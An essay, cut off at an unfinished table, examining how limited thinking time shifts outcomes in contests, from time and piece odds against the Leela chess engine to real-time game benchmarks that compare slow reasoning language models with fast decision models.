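When two humans share a short clock, both play worse, which limits how far the clock can change the gap between them. Handicap chess against a computer shows what happens when only one side is short of time. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search, is far too strong for any human in a normal game, so its developers run versions on Lichess that give odds, starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. These versions usually move within a second or two, whether the human has one minute for the game or ninety. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that the time limit therefore affects essentially only the human.

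### A rook down in blitz and in classical chess

On 29 November 2025, 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played the chess engine Leela with 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Wins and draws earned prize money, and Leela started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares those 31 games with 59 online blitz games, also at rook odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Most of the blitz games gave the human three minutes plus two seconds per move.

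| Format | Average rating of opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
| Classical | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |

A performance rating is the rating that best matches a player's results against opponents of known strength. Leela's performance rating when it starts a rook down is therefore the rating a human would need to break even with it at those odds. In blitz, that rating is higher than 2,839, the rating of the top-rated player in August 2025. In classical chess, it is about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. The two ratings differ by 588 points, so by the Elo formula, someone who broke even in the classical games would score only about 3 percent in blitz.

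The comparison has several weaknesses. The two sets of opponents were different people, and Leela did better against stronger ones. Using its performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem, 2,417, would reduce the difference to about 490 points. The developers say Leela's settings treat the opponent as strong enough to break even, so it often accepts an early draw that a weaker player is happy to take. Twelve of the 17 players who faced rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the classical figure may also be too low. The grandmasters in the blitz games had chosen to play online, with no tournament at stake.

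Luck matters less, because it is very unlikely to account for the whole difference between the two ratings. A rough 95 percent margin, calculated from the wins, draws and losses, is about 120 points either way for the classical rating and 95 for the blitz rating, so the true difference could still be much larger or smaller than the measured one.

### The same handicap at other speeds

Comparing the same person at several speeds would be better, and there is a little evidence of this kind. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a December 2024 match in which Leela gave knight odds to the grandmaster Awonder Liang. Liang drew four and lost six of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds. In the four slower games, he won one and drew three. David Navara, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, showed no such pattern in March 2024. He scored 75 percent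 in the fastest games and 63 percent in the rest, but he faced an older version that had no network trained for handicaps.

In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2,473, played eight games at knight odds with an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds per move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds bots, reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. The day after the match, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played nine blitz games at the same handicap and lost 8.5 to 0.5.

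Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, did little better. He lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds in May 2025, according to Kaufman's posts in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025). Before that, players from the world's top 50 had played 80 games against the same version without a win, scoring 4 percent. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura also lost a blitz match at rook odds, 9.5–4.5.

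The developers had seen the pattern with their first version. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, estimates Leela's strength at knight odds as 2,630 in rapid games and 2,700 in blitz, after converting from Lichess's ratings, which run higher. Leela won all but two of about 180 games played with one minute plus one second per move, and drew the other two. The developers concluded that for any player good enough to beat Leela at knight odds in a long game, there must be some "fair time control" at which the two are evenly matched.

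In 2026 Leela's developers offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat it over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. With three minutes per game and no added time, Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so the developers allowed an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the extra second lowered Leela's performance rating by more than 100 points. Beating Leela took over 70 moves on average, so the change gave a player about 40 percent more time. Some of the players' improvement probably came from practice, because most played the slower games after the faster ones. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, by 20 points to 14, and even he had a losing record on his first day.

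Most games against the bots are casual, which adds other biases. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing carry on. Players may also resign early because they can immediately start another game. Both habits make Leela look stronger than it is. Players may also copy Leela's pace and move faster than they need to. They would then benefit less from a long time limit than they could, so the true effect of time may be larger than these games show. Ratings from different websites and speeds add further uncertainty because, as Stockfish's developers warn about engines, ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare.

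### Why the gap widens

When two humans play each other with less time, the stronger player tends to lose slightly more strength than the weaker one. When a human plays Leela and only the human has less time, Leela plays as well as before, so its lead grows by however much strength the human loses.

The rook-odds games give a rough idea of how much that is. In a 60-move game, the blitz limit allows the human five minutes and the classical limit two hours, or 24 times as long. The difference of 588 points, spread evenly across the doublings in that range, is nearly 130 points per doubling of the human's time. Using only the titled players in Jerusalem gives about 105. In the discussion of Nakamura's match, Kaufman estimates that tripling a top player's time from a blitz limit adds roughly 200 points, or about 125 per doubling.

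Suppose that doubling the thinking time adds 130 points to a stronger player's rating and 120 to a weaker player's. Halving both players' time then narrows the gap by 10 points, while halving only the weaker player's time widens it by 120.

The handicap probably adds to this effect. A human with an extra rook starts with a winning position and mainly has to avoid mistakes, which takes careful checking. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with less than 97 percent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with more than 90 percent. Leela won by creating complications that masters can usually work out given enough time. Its developers think extra time helps the side with more material much more than it helps the other side.

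Leela's style also suits hurried human opponents. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds chess, creating and keeping up tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the engine may even have to sacrifice more pawns to get winning chances. The odds networks also trained against programs that imitate human players. In the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, Kaufman responds to the suggestion that such play would fail against other engines. He says the odds bots do about as well against programs that imitate humans as against humans of the same strength. They also do better than normal engines when giving odds to other opponents, he says, though by a smaller margin. Even so, a strong opponent that knew nothing about human mistakes might gain less from a human's lack of time.

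### What extra time is worth to an engine

Leela stops after examining a fixed number of positions, so the results do not show how well it would play if it used as much time as the human. During Benjamin's match, the developers raised the limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, which increased Leela's thinking time from about one second to one and a half. Leela lost two and drew one of the three games before the change, then won one and drew four after it. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement might be a coincidence.

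*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured the effect of search more systematically, using a program that had learned chess by playing against itself for two and a half days. Each rating comes from 100 games against Stockfish 13 with a fixed amount of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
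| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

With no search, the program relies on what it learned in training and plays at a rating of 1,658. The first hundred searches raise its rating more than the next 9,900 do, and even the largest search takes less than five seconds per move.

Earlier tests of finished engines found a similar decline. In a 2021 test by rebel13.nl, eleven engines each played against a copy of themselves that had half as much thinking time. Stockfish 14, the strongest at the time, gained 38 points when its time doubled from one second per move to two, but only 24 when it doubled from eight seconds to sixteen. Fruit 2.1, about 1,000 points weaker, gained 121 and 112 points from the same doublings. Blass writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that by March 2026, doubling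 the speed of a top engine added almost no points, compared with about 70 in the past.

Some of this decline comes from draws. If the better of two engines never loses but draws 90 percent of its games, it scores 55 percent, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 35 points. According to its announcement, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17 but won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. A pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.

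Engine testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from positions that favour one side. Stockfish's *Useful data* compares version 17 with version 14 from both kinds of opening, with equal clocks:

| Openings | Lead with 10 seconds per game | Lead with 60 seconds per game |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 108 points | 72 points |
| Unbalanced | 165 points | 164 points |

Both engines also got a little extra time per move. With more time, the gap hardly changed from unbalanced openings. It appeared to narrow by a third from balanced openings, but at the longer limit 62 percent of those pairs ended level, compared with 15 percent from unbalanced openings.

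Measured in time, the newer version's advantage was larger in the longer games. The older version needed about six times as much time to break even in the short games and, according to Stockfish's developers, 16 times as much in the longer ones. An extra second helps an engine less when it already has plenty of time, so the weaker engine needs many more of them to make up for the same difference in quality. Time pressure can therefore widen a gap in ratings, as it does in balanced openings here, and still reduce the multiple of time the weaker engine needs to close it.

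In Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a hobbyist's test from 2026, Stockfish 18 had nine seconds for each game and Houdini 6, a leading engine of an earlier generation, had 15 minutes. Stockfish won 41 of the 100 games, drew 49 and lost 10. Houdini did better against 20 other engines that also had nine seconds, scoring 52.5 percent after 240 games. A hundredfold advantage in time therefore roughly made up for the improvements in a typical modern engine, but not for those in the best one.

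### Slowing the stronger side in StarCraft II

StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, continues while a player thinks, unlike chess, where the position stays the same. In late 2024 a researcher used it to test how much delay would cancel out a better planner's advantage over a faster but weaker opponent.

The planner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated language model. It received a text description of the game and replied with a list of actions, which the program carried out in order. When the game paused for each reply, the model had won about half its games against the built-in opponent's fifth level of difficulty. In real time it won none. The researcher therefore switched to the easiest level, a set of fixed rules that could react at once, and added delays on top of the model's average response time of 6.2 seconds, with ten games at each setting.

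| Average response time | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 10 |
| 18 seconds | 9 |
| 25 seconds | 7 |
| 31 seconds | 2 |
| 37 seconds | 0 |

The delay did not change the model itself, and tripling its response time did little harm. But it won seven of ten games at four times its normal response time and only two of ten at five times. With so few games, the exact point of collapse is uncertain. In one losing game the model correctly noted that it needed more buildings and fighting units, but it had left over 12,000 of the main resource unspent and its army consisted entirely of workers. The researcher argued that its decisions were sound but that it responded to changes too slowly. The unspent resources fit that explanation, but they could also be the result of poor planning.

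The researcher acknowledged that any player will lose if the delay is long enough, so the useful question is how quickly performance declines. The setup could not measure this very precisely. The game did not provide a detailed record of the built-in opponent's actions, so the researcher could not compare how often the two sides acted. Some actions also take longer than others, and agents with different strategies may use different mixes of them.

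A critic raised the more serious objection that the model had never trained at these speeds, so its results may exaggerate the harm of being slow. A player that knew it would be slow could concentrate on its economy and build defences that fire automatically, while a fast player would control individual units closely. The critic suggested training agents from scratch at many speed ratios in a much simpler game. The researcher replied that a model with better reasoning might work out for itself that it was slow and change its strategy, but the experiment did not test such a model.

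### Trading speed, skill and material

Leela's developers estimate that to break even in a classical match, a human needs a rating of about 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds. An extra rook is therefore worth about 200 points more to the human than an extra knight, which is also Kaufman's estimate of the gain from tripling a top player's time from a blitz limit. Larger differences in time matter more than this difference in material. A human needs a rating of 2,600 to break even with an extra knight and two hours, but 2,909 with an extra rook and five minutes.

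These rates change with the players and the conditions. According to *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, the number of rating points a pawn is worth depends on how strong the players are. A contributor to the forum thread *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat top humans?* (Blass and others, 2025) cites older estimates of 800 points for a knight and 1,250 for a rook, a difference of 450 instead of 200.

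Computation done before a game can replace much of the thinking during it. Navara scored 75 percent in blitz against Leela's older network, while Liang, with nearly the same rating, scored 20 percent against the specialized network nine months later. The difference is about 430 rating points, more than a human gains from three doublings of thinking time, although it rests on only 16 games. Braun also trained a network with about one-thirteenth as many parameters as the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached a rating of 2,873, no better than the full network with 1,000. Each search by the small network takes less computation, but the saving is far too small to offset needing a hundred times as many searches.

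Chess probably makes such trades look easier than they are in most other settings. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can quickly and easily play millions of complete practice games and know for certain who won each one. Leela could therefore prepare for exactly the kind of contest it would face. In a less predictable setting, some of that preparation would be wrong, and the agent would have to run slow experiments or wait for events to find out. Leela can also lose a piece and still move as often as its opponent, whereas a company short of money may be unable to carry out its best plan at all. The human cannot call in help or change the rules, and loses by refusing to continue.

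Human opponents also learn. Xiong went from a losing record to winning the prize within a single challenge. In the thread on the largest possible odds, Blass expects that top players who tied a classical match against an engine would do better in a rematch. Leela's networks did not adapt to particular opponents, so some of its results may depend on players' unfamiliarity with odds chess.

However, chess limits what a faster agent can do because players take turns. Leela cannot make several moves while the human considers one. In StarCraft II a faster agent can, and a very weak program beat a better planner in that game simply by continuing to act while the planner was thinking.

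## How do AI models fare when the world does not wait?

The StarCraft II experiment added an artificial delay to one outdated model. Many newer language models are slow even without an added delay, because they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. A model reads a text description of the game's current state and chooses from a list of legal actions. The game continues under the previous command until the model answers, so Mario may run into an enemy while the model is still deciding whether to jump.

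### The same games, paused and running

The researchers' main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a "decision model" that took about half a second. A decision model rates the available options instead of writing text. Both models played 60 test tasks with the game paused during each response, and again with the game running at three different speeds. Scores go from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. These are the averages over the six types of game:

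| Game speed | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during responses | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times normal | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types of game when the games were paused, but Jev did better in all six when they kept running. In Snake, the snake makes about 21 moves in the time GPT-6.1-sol typically takes to respond. GPT-6.1-sol ate one piece of food in ten games, while Jev averaged about 13 per game. The two models' performance profiles cross, like those of the quick and the deep agent described earlier, and a player in these games has to respond long before the crossing point. Jev's lead narrowed when the games were sped up further, because GPT-6.1-sol's scores were already so low that they could hardly fall.

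Speed alone was not enough for a good score. Without further training or advice, the highest average in the running games was 16.6, achieved by the large version of StartLux, another decision model, which took 0.82 seconds to answer. The small version answered in 0.28 seconds and averaged 12.2. In Tetris, the large version scored 33 and the small one 8. In Snake, where the large version usually took longer to answer than a single move lasted, it scored 2 and the small one 22.

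GPT-6.1-sol's result also depends on its reasoning effort, which the researchers set to medium. It would probably have answered sooner at a lower setting. Its score is good evidence that slow responses can ruin a capable model's play, but weaker evidence about how well it could play if it responded faster.

A slower model beat Jev in a different test with almost the same name, *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Models worked from screenshots on 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. One task was to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. The best success rate in real time was 44 percent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts at 36 percent of the tasks, compared with only 8 percent for Jev, although Jev answered in under a second.

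Tang and colleagues also gave the tasks to 27 people. In the games, people succeeded in 72 percent of their attempts and the best model in 32 percent. On average, people acted every 0.87 seconds and the models every 2.9 seconds or more. On the websites, people succeeded only 7 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers attribute people's low score to their needing more time to understand unfamiliar rules. So the models reacted more slowly than people but read instructions much faster, and which of these mattered more depended on the task.

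### Thinking too long and thinking too little

RealtimeBench's games differ in both difficulty and speed, so their effects are hard to separate. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied difficulty and speed separately in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking with a partner who acts independently. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model generates one after another. The game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, so the results do not depend on hardware speed.

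They compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The planning agent, R1, reasons for as long as it likes and then carries out a series of moves. The reactive agent, V3, answers within every step. On tasks of medium difficulty, their average scores, out of a maximum of 1, were these:

| Tokens per game step | Planning agent | Reactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
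| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The planning agent failed under time pressure because it acted on old information. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about a position from several moves earlier and crashed into a wall. The reactive agent never ran out of time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the tasks went from easy to hard. In Snake, it tended to go for the nearest apple and trap itself.

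The planning agent, R1, performed poorly as a reactive agent. When forced to stop reasoning at the limit, it averaged 0.01 because it usually had no move ready. Its performance profile was close to a step function, with hardly any benefit until the reasoning was complete.

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect outside arcade games, in simulated fires, floods and storms where an agent has to rescue valuable objects. When the fire paused while the models reasoned, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77 percent of the objects' value, and GPT-3.5, an older and much weaker model, saved 65 percent. When the fire kept burning, Claude saved 10 percent and GPT-3.5 saved 44 percent. Across the three kinds of disaster, Claude took 13 seconds per decision and managed four actions per attempt, while GPT-3.5 took 2.5 seconds and managed eleven. The agent stood still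 while it waited for an answer, so the simulation may exaggerate the harm from slow decisions for robots that can keep moving.

### How much skill a fast agent needs

Models of different sizes from the same family offer a cleaner comparison, because they were trained similarly. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also compressed some models by storing these numbers less precisely, which makes a model faster but can make its answers worse. The models played the fighting game Street Fighter and traded shares in a simulation that gave better prices to whoever responded first.

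| Contest | Parameters | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 0.71 seconds | 26.5% daily gain |
| Trading | 14 billion, uncompressed | 1.30 seconds | 17.2% daily gain |
| Trading | 7 billion, uncompressed | 0.62 seconds | 3.3% daily loss |
| Trading | 7 billion | 0.39 seconds | 12.9% daily loss |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 0.35 seconds | 2.3 rating points |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 0.20 seconds | 6.0 rating points |
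| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 0.14 seconds | −1.3 rating points |

The largest model won at trading even though it was the slowest. More speed helped it but hurt the 7-billion-parameter model, which often made bad trades and made them sooner when it ran faster. The trading data covered two companies' shares on a single day, so these results can't reliably predict profits in real markets. In Street Fighter, a smaller model won, but the fastest one did poorly. Each action in that game takes about a fifth of a second, so a model gains nothing by answering faster than that.

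In *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models fought one another in a shooting game. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 3.2 seconds to respond, and a small Qwen model took a tenth of a second. When the game waited for every player, Gemini scored 0.82 out of 1 and Qwen scored 0.09. When the game updated every 40 milliseconds without waiting, Gemini scored 0.54 and Qwen scored 0.12. The gap narrowed from 0.73 to 0.42, but the slower model was still far ahead.

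That is surprising, because a command lasted for only one update and Gemini's character stood still for about 80 of every 81. It survived because its quick opponents played so badly. In a second tournament, the small Qwen model scored only 0.02 more than a program that pressed buttons at random. In the same tournament, a larger Qwen model beat a bot that followed a short list of hand-written rules by 0.45 to 0.25 when the game waited, but scored 0.25 to the bot's 0.31 when the game kept running. A fast opponent therefore needs some skill before its speed is dangerous, but a few good rules may be enough.

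### Reasoning effort and faster hardware

Part of a model's delay depends on how much it reasons. When the tasks were paused, more reasoning effort improved the success rate of all six models that Tang and colleagues compared. In real time, the effect was mixed. More effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16 to 8 percent but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's from 6 to 8 percent. In a board game with ten seconds for each move, Gemini 3.8 Flash included the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking the coordinates of its move and answered after 12.5 seconds. An AI judge attributed 19 percent of all failed attempts to this kind of failure to fit reasoning to the available time.

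The rest of the delay depends on the hardware. Tang and colleagues made the tasks advance by one second each time the model generated a fixed number of tokens. Raising that number simulates faster hardware. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 30 percent of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44 percent at 64, and 62 percent when thinking took no time. The figures for Kimi-K3 were 22, 24 and 60 percent. Faster hardware could remove much of the handicap, although Kimi-K3 would need far more than a doubling of speed.

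Some of the published delays will look very long in a few years. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment using DeepSeek's own service, measuring time in seconds instead of tokens. The service generated about 21 tokens per second, so they had to let each step of the game last six minutes. On hardware a hundred times as fast, the same reasoning would fit into a step of less than four seconds. GPT-6.1-sol would have to be about 21 times as fast to answer within one move of RealtimeBench's Snake.

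In a game that runs at a fixed speed, faster hardware should eventually favour the better reasoner again. Once both models can answer before the next move is due, as with the fifth-of-a-second limit in Street Fighter, only the quality of the move matters. The result is less certain when a rival sets the pace, because the rival can buy the same hardware. If GPT-6.1-sol and Jev both became ten times as fast, Jev would still respond 36 times for every response from GPT-6.1-sol. Developers may also use the extra speed to run larger models or longer chains of reasoning, in which case responses would take as long as before.

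### Running a fast and a slow model together

A system can run a fast model and a slow one at the same time, as the theory of fast and slow thinking suggests, and Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker does this. The slow model reasons without interruption from the state of the game when it started reasoning. Towards the end of each game step, the fast model reads the latest observation and everything the slow model has written so far, then picks a move. Its instructions are to treat the slow model's reasoning as advice that may be out of date.

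Unlike earlier designs, this one lets the fast model use the slow model's reasoning before the plan is finished. In one game of Snake, the slow model had worked out that the nearest apple would lead the snake into a trap, but had not yet chosen an alternative. The fast model used this partial reasoning to head for a safer apple.

As the time allowed per step shrank from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planning agent's fell from 0.92 to 0.05. AgileThinker also held up better than the reactive agent as the tasks got harder, scoring 0.50 on the hardest against the reactive agent's 0.15. It had no advantage when there was plenty of time. In Snake with 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent scored 0.96 by itself and AgileThinker scored 0.83.

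Two models running side by side use more computing power than one, which could explain the improvement. In a control experiment, the two models took turns, so that together they generated no more tokens than a single model would. At 8,000 tokens per step, the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, well above the reactive agent's 0.39. Most of the benefit therefore came from dividing the work. When the fast model had only 500 of the 8,000 tokens, it could not use the other model's advice properly. The best allowance for the fast model was about 5,000 tokens in the road-crossing game and 2,000 in the other two.

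Zheng and colleagues built a system for their rescue simulations that consults its slow planning model less often. This language model writes an ordered list of objects to save, and the agent works through it without consulting the model again unless the situation changes enough. A simple formula measures that change by counting elapsed time, the agent's movements, changes to the objects and the spread of the hazard. If the total passes a threshold, the model writes a new list. A second model checks the current action in the background and interrupts only if it finds a better one. The system saved 44 percent of the objects' value on average, compared with 25 percent for the best ordinary model. Some of the improvement came from extra training, since the system's models had learned from 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5. GPT-3.5 with similar training but without the system saved 35 percent.

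### Letting a slow model write rules for a fast one

GPT-5 saved only 21 percent of the value when its thinking time counted. But when it demonstrated good decisions beforehand to a weaker and faster model, that model became better at the task than either had been.

Pan and colleagues developed a similar idea into a method they call Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement, or TORSI. GPT-6.1-sol acts as the teacher and Jev as the student. The teacher never takes part in a scored game. Each round of teaching has four steps:

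1. Jev plays ten practice tasks at live speed, and the system records what it observed, how long it took to respond and what happened.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures. It returns to saved points in the practice games and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed down, since the recordings cannot reveal what a different move would have done.
3. GPT-6.1-sol drafts some rules, and Jev tries them at live speed. A correction that works in a paused game may fail when the command arrives half a second late, in which case the teacher revises it.
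4. Jev plays ten further tasks with the finished rules. They replace the old rules only if its average score improves.

The next round starts from the mistakes Jev still makes. The rules are short and general. In Mario, after landing, Jev should release the jump button before jumping again. In Snake, it should keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end.

After two rounds of teaching, Jev's average score on tasks that neither model had practised rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with improvements in all six types of game. That closed about a third of the gap to the 43.9 that GPT-6.1-sol reached with the games paused. The teaching cost about $24 in fees, roughly the same as having GPT-6.1-sol play 48 tasks live, nearly all of which it failed.

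The practice games seem to have been essential. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote its rules from the recorded failures alone, Jev averaged 13.1 after one round, slightly worse than with no new rules. It made little difference if only the teacher or only the student practiced, but when both practiced, Jev averaged 19.4. The versions did not all get the same amount of practice, so the comparison is not quite fair.

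The same rules, without any adjustment, raised the average scores of three other models. The small version of StartLux doubled its score, from 12.2 to 25.1, but more than four-fifths of this gain came from one type of game. The large version improved on average but got worse at Tetris, where it had been far better than Jev. Rules that correct one player's mistakes can evidently hinder a player that does not make them.

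Pan and colleagues' experiment shows that a slow model's reasoning can be useful in a fast game. But they used the same teacher model to write the rules throughout, so we don't know how much the usefulness of the rules depends on the teacher's intelligence.

### Training a model under a live clock

Most reasoning models have been trained in settings where nothing happens until they answer, so their training has not rewarded speed. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made three changes to the usual training and used it to train a small, 4-billion-parameter language model on versions of Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game.

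The researchers first let the games keep running while the model reasoned during training, so it lost points when it took too long. On familiar Snake tasks with the tightest limit, 50 tokens per game step, this raised its score from 0.02 to 0.55 out of 1. Next, they inserted each new observation into the model's reasoning as it arrived, so that the model could revise its decision partway through. This raised the score to 0.60. Finally, they started training at 1,600 tokens per step and gradually reduced the number, which let the model learn to reason well before it had to reason quickly. This raised the score to 0.85.

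The strongest alternative, S1, cuts off the model's reasoning at a fixed limit. The researchers trained it with that limit, so it had also learned to work under time pressure. When they reduced the time per step from 400 tokens to 50, S1 lost 43 percent of its reward on familiar tasks, while the model with all three changes lost 18 percent. On tasks that neither was trained on, S1 lost 54 percent and the other model lost 31 percent.

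The models also failed in different ways. On an unfamiliar Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, a model trained in paused games lost every game because a car hit it before it acted. S1 always acted in time but lost 76 percent of its games through wrong moves. The model with all three changes won 69 percent of its games, acted too late in 19 percent and made a wrong move in 12 percent.

In this comparison, AgileThinker earned 18 percent of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks, while the newly trained model earned 83 percent. However, the researchers built their version of AgileThinker from a small model that had trained only in paused games. A pair of models trained in live games might do better than either method alone. The results also come from one small model in two simple games, and the gradual schedule requires control over the speed of the world, which nobody has outside a simulation.

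Researchers can also train only the decision about when to think. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) took game-playing programs that search through possible moves and added a small network that chooses how long to search at each position. They left the search itself unchanged. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the network can choose a search time of one to four frames. While the search runs, a quick policy keeps the player moving, and the search accounts for those moves so that it plans for the position that will exist when it finishes. The network did better than any fixed search time in all three games and in two board games with clocks.

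In the three moving games, the average amount of search per frame was the same whatever the network chose, so the gain came from better timing rather than more computation. The network applies the idea of the value of computation, using estimates learned from experience. Running it takes far less time than the search it controls, so it also avoids most of the regress of thinking about thinking.

### When deliberation can be stored

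TORSI's rules and Schneider and colleagues' training are both advance computation. Whether such preparation is worthwhile depends on how often the results will be useful and what happens when they are wrong. Suppose that preparing a rule costs C points and that the agent applies it n times. In a share q of these cases the rule fits the situation and gains g points. In the rest it does not fit and loses h points. Preparation pays if

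n[qg − (1 − q)h] > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that the preparation uses up 1,000 points, each good use of the rule gains 5 and each bad use loses 20. If the rule fits 90 percent of the time, the agent gains an average of 2.5 points per use and recovers the 1,000 points after 400 uses. If it fits 80 percent of the time, the gains and losses cancel out, and the agent never recovers those points, however often it uses the rule.

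The agent must also be able to recognise quickly which rule applies, and to find out in advance whether the rule works. Games are ideal for this. The teacher in TORSI could return to a saved position and try another move any number of times. A firm planning a takeover or a surgeon facing a rare complication cannot go back and try again.

Wen and colleagues tested a particularly compact way to store a plan, in which R1 wrote a short program that chose the moves from then on. In the road-crossing game with 8,000 tokens per step, the program scored 0.70, while R1's ordinary plans scored 0.23. The road has so few possible positions that a program can check every route. In Snake, the programs never scored above 0.24, even with four times as many tokens. One program searched only five moves ahead and so missed traps that took longer to close. In the cooking game, a program based its moves on what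 the cook was holding but not on what the partner was likely to do. When every pot was full, a cook holding an onion stood still instead of putting it down and serving the soup.

### Where stored deliberation fails

Storage is limited, and the number of possible situations grows very fast. One of Schneider and colleagues' Snake boards has 80 squares and five boulders. The boulders, one piece of food and the snake's head can be arranged on it in about 133 billion ways, not counting the positions of the snake's body. A table of the best move for each arrangement would take up about 33 gigabytes, roughly four times as much as the language model they trained. A rule such as "keep an escape route open" covers nearly all of these cases in one sentence, but a player who follows it still has to work out which squares lead to an escape. Shorter rules usually leave more thinking to do at the moment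 of action.

Relying on stored knowledge works less well when a task is unfamiliar. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model to answer at once, without reasoning, so it could use only what it had already learned about the game. Time pressure did not affect it, but its average reward was 28 percent lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, while none of the models that reasoned lost more than 10 percent. The unfamiliar tasks were only variations on the old games, such as eating the food in numerical order, and a larger change would probably have lowered rewards further. Pan and colleagues tested their rules on new levels of the games for which the teacher had written them, so their results don't show how much the rules would help in a new game.

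Checking whether a plan is out of date, as Zheng and colleagues' system does, reduces but does not eliminate the harm from novelty. The check is quick because it only compares a few quantities with their earlier values. It can detect that the fire has spread but cannot supply a new plan, so the agent then has to wait for the slow model or fall back on a simpler rule.

Stored rules can do more harm than good against an opponent who adapts, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. The hand-written bot in *ROAR* did well against models that were too slow to respond to it, but lost to the same models when the game waited for them. Hardly any of these tests involved an opponent who could study a player's habits over many games, so they probably make stored rules look safer than they are. Jeffery Xiong could study Leela's habits in this way, and his results improved.

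An agent can protect itself by choosing at random, but in a game like rock-paper-scissors it can then expect no better than an even score. It can instead revise its rules between contests, as TORSI does after each round. If both sides do this, the one that finds and corrects weaknesses sooner has the advantage. These revisions may take hours or days, so a slow but capable reasoner can help with them even if it is hopeless at the game itself.

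## Which real contests depend on thinking time?

Games usually give a player between a fraction of a second and a few hours to think, but the range is far wider outside games. A trading firm may win a race for shares by a few millionths of a second, while a drug's developers may work for ten years before they know whether it helps patients.

Response times roughly show who can compete at each speed. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports an average delay between seeing and reacting of 220 milliseconds for expert drone pilots and 40 milliseconds for its autonomous drone. In the stock-exchange data analysed in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021), the fastest reaction to news from the exchange took 29 microseconds (millionths of a second). General AI models are much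 slower than these specialized machines. In the real-time games, the fast model Jev took about half a second to respond, and the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds.

| Activity | How long a decision can wait | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
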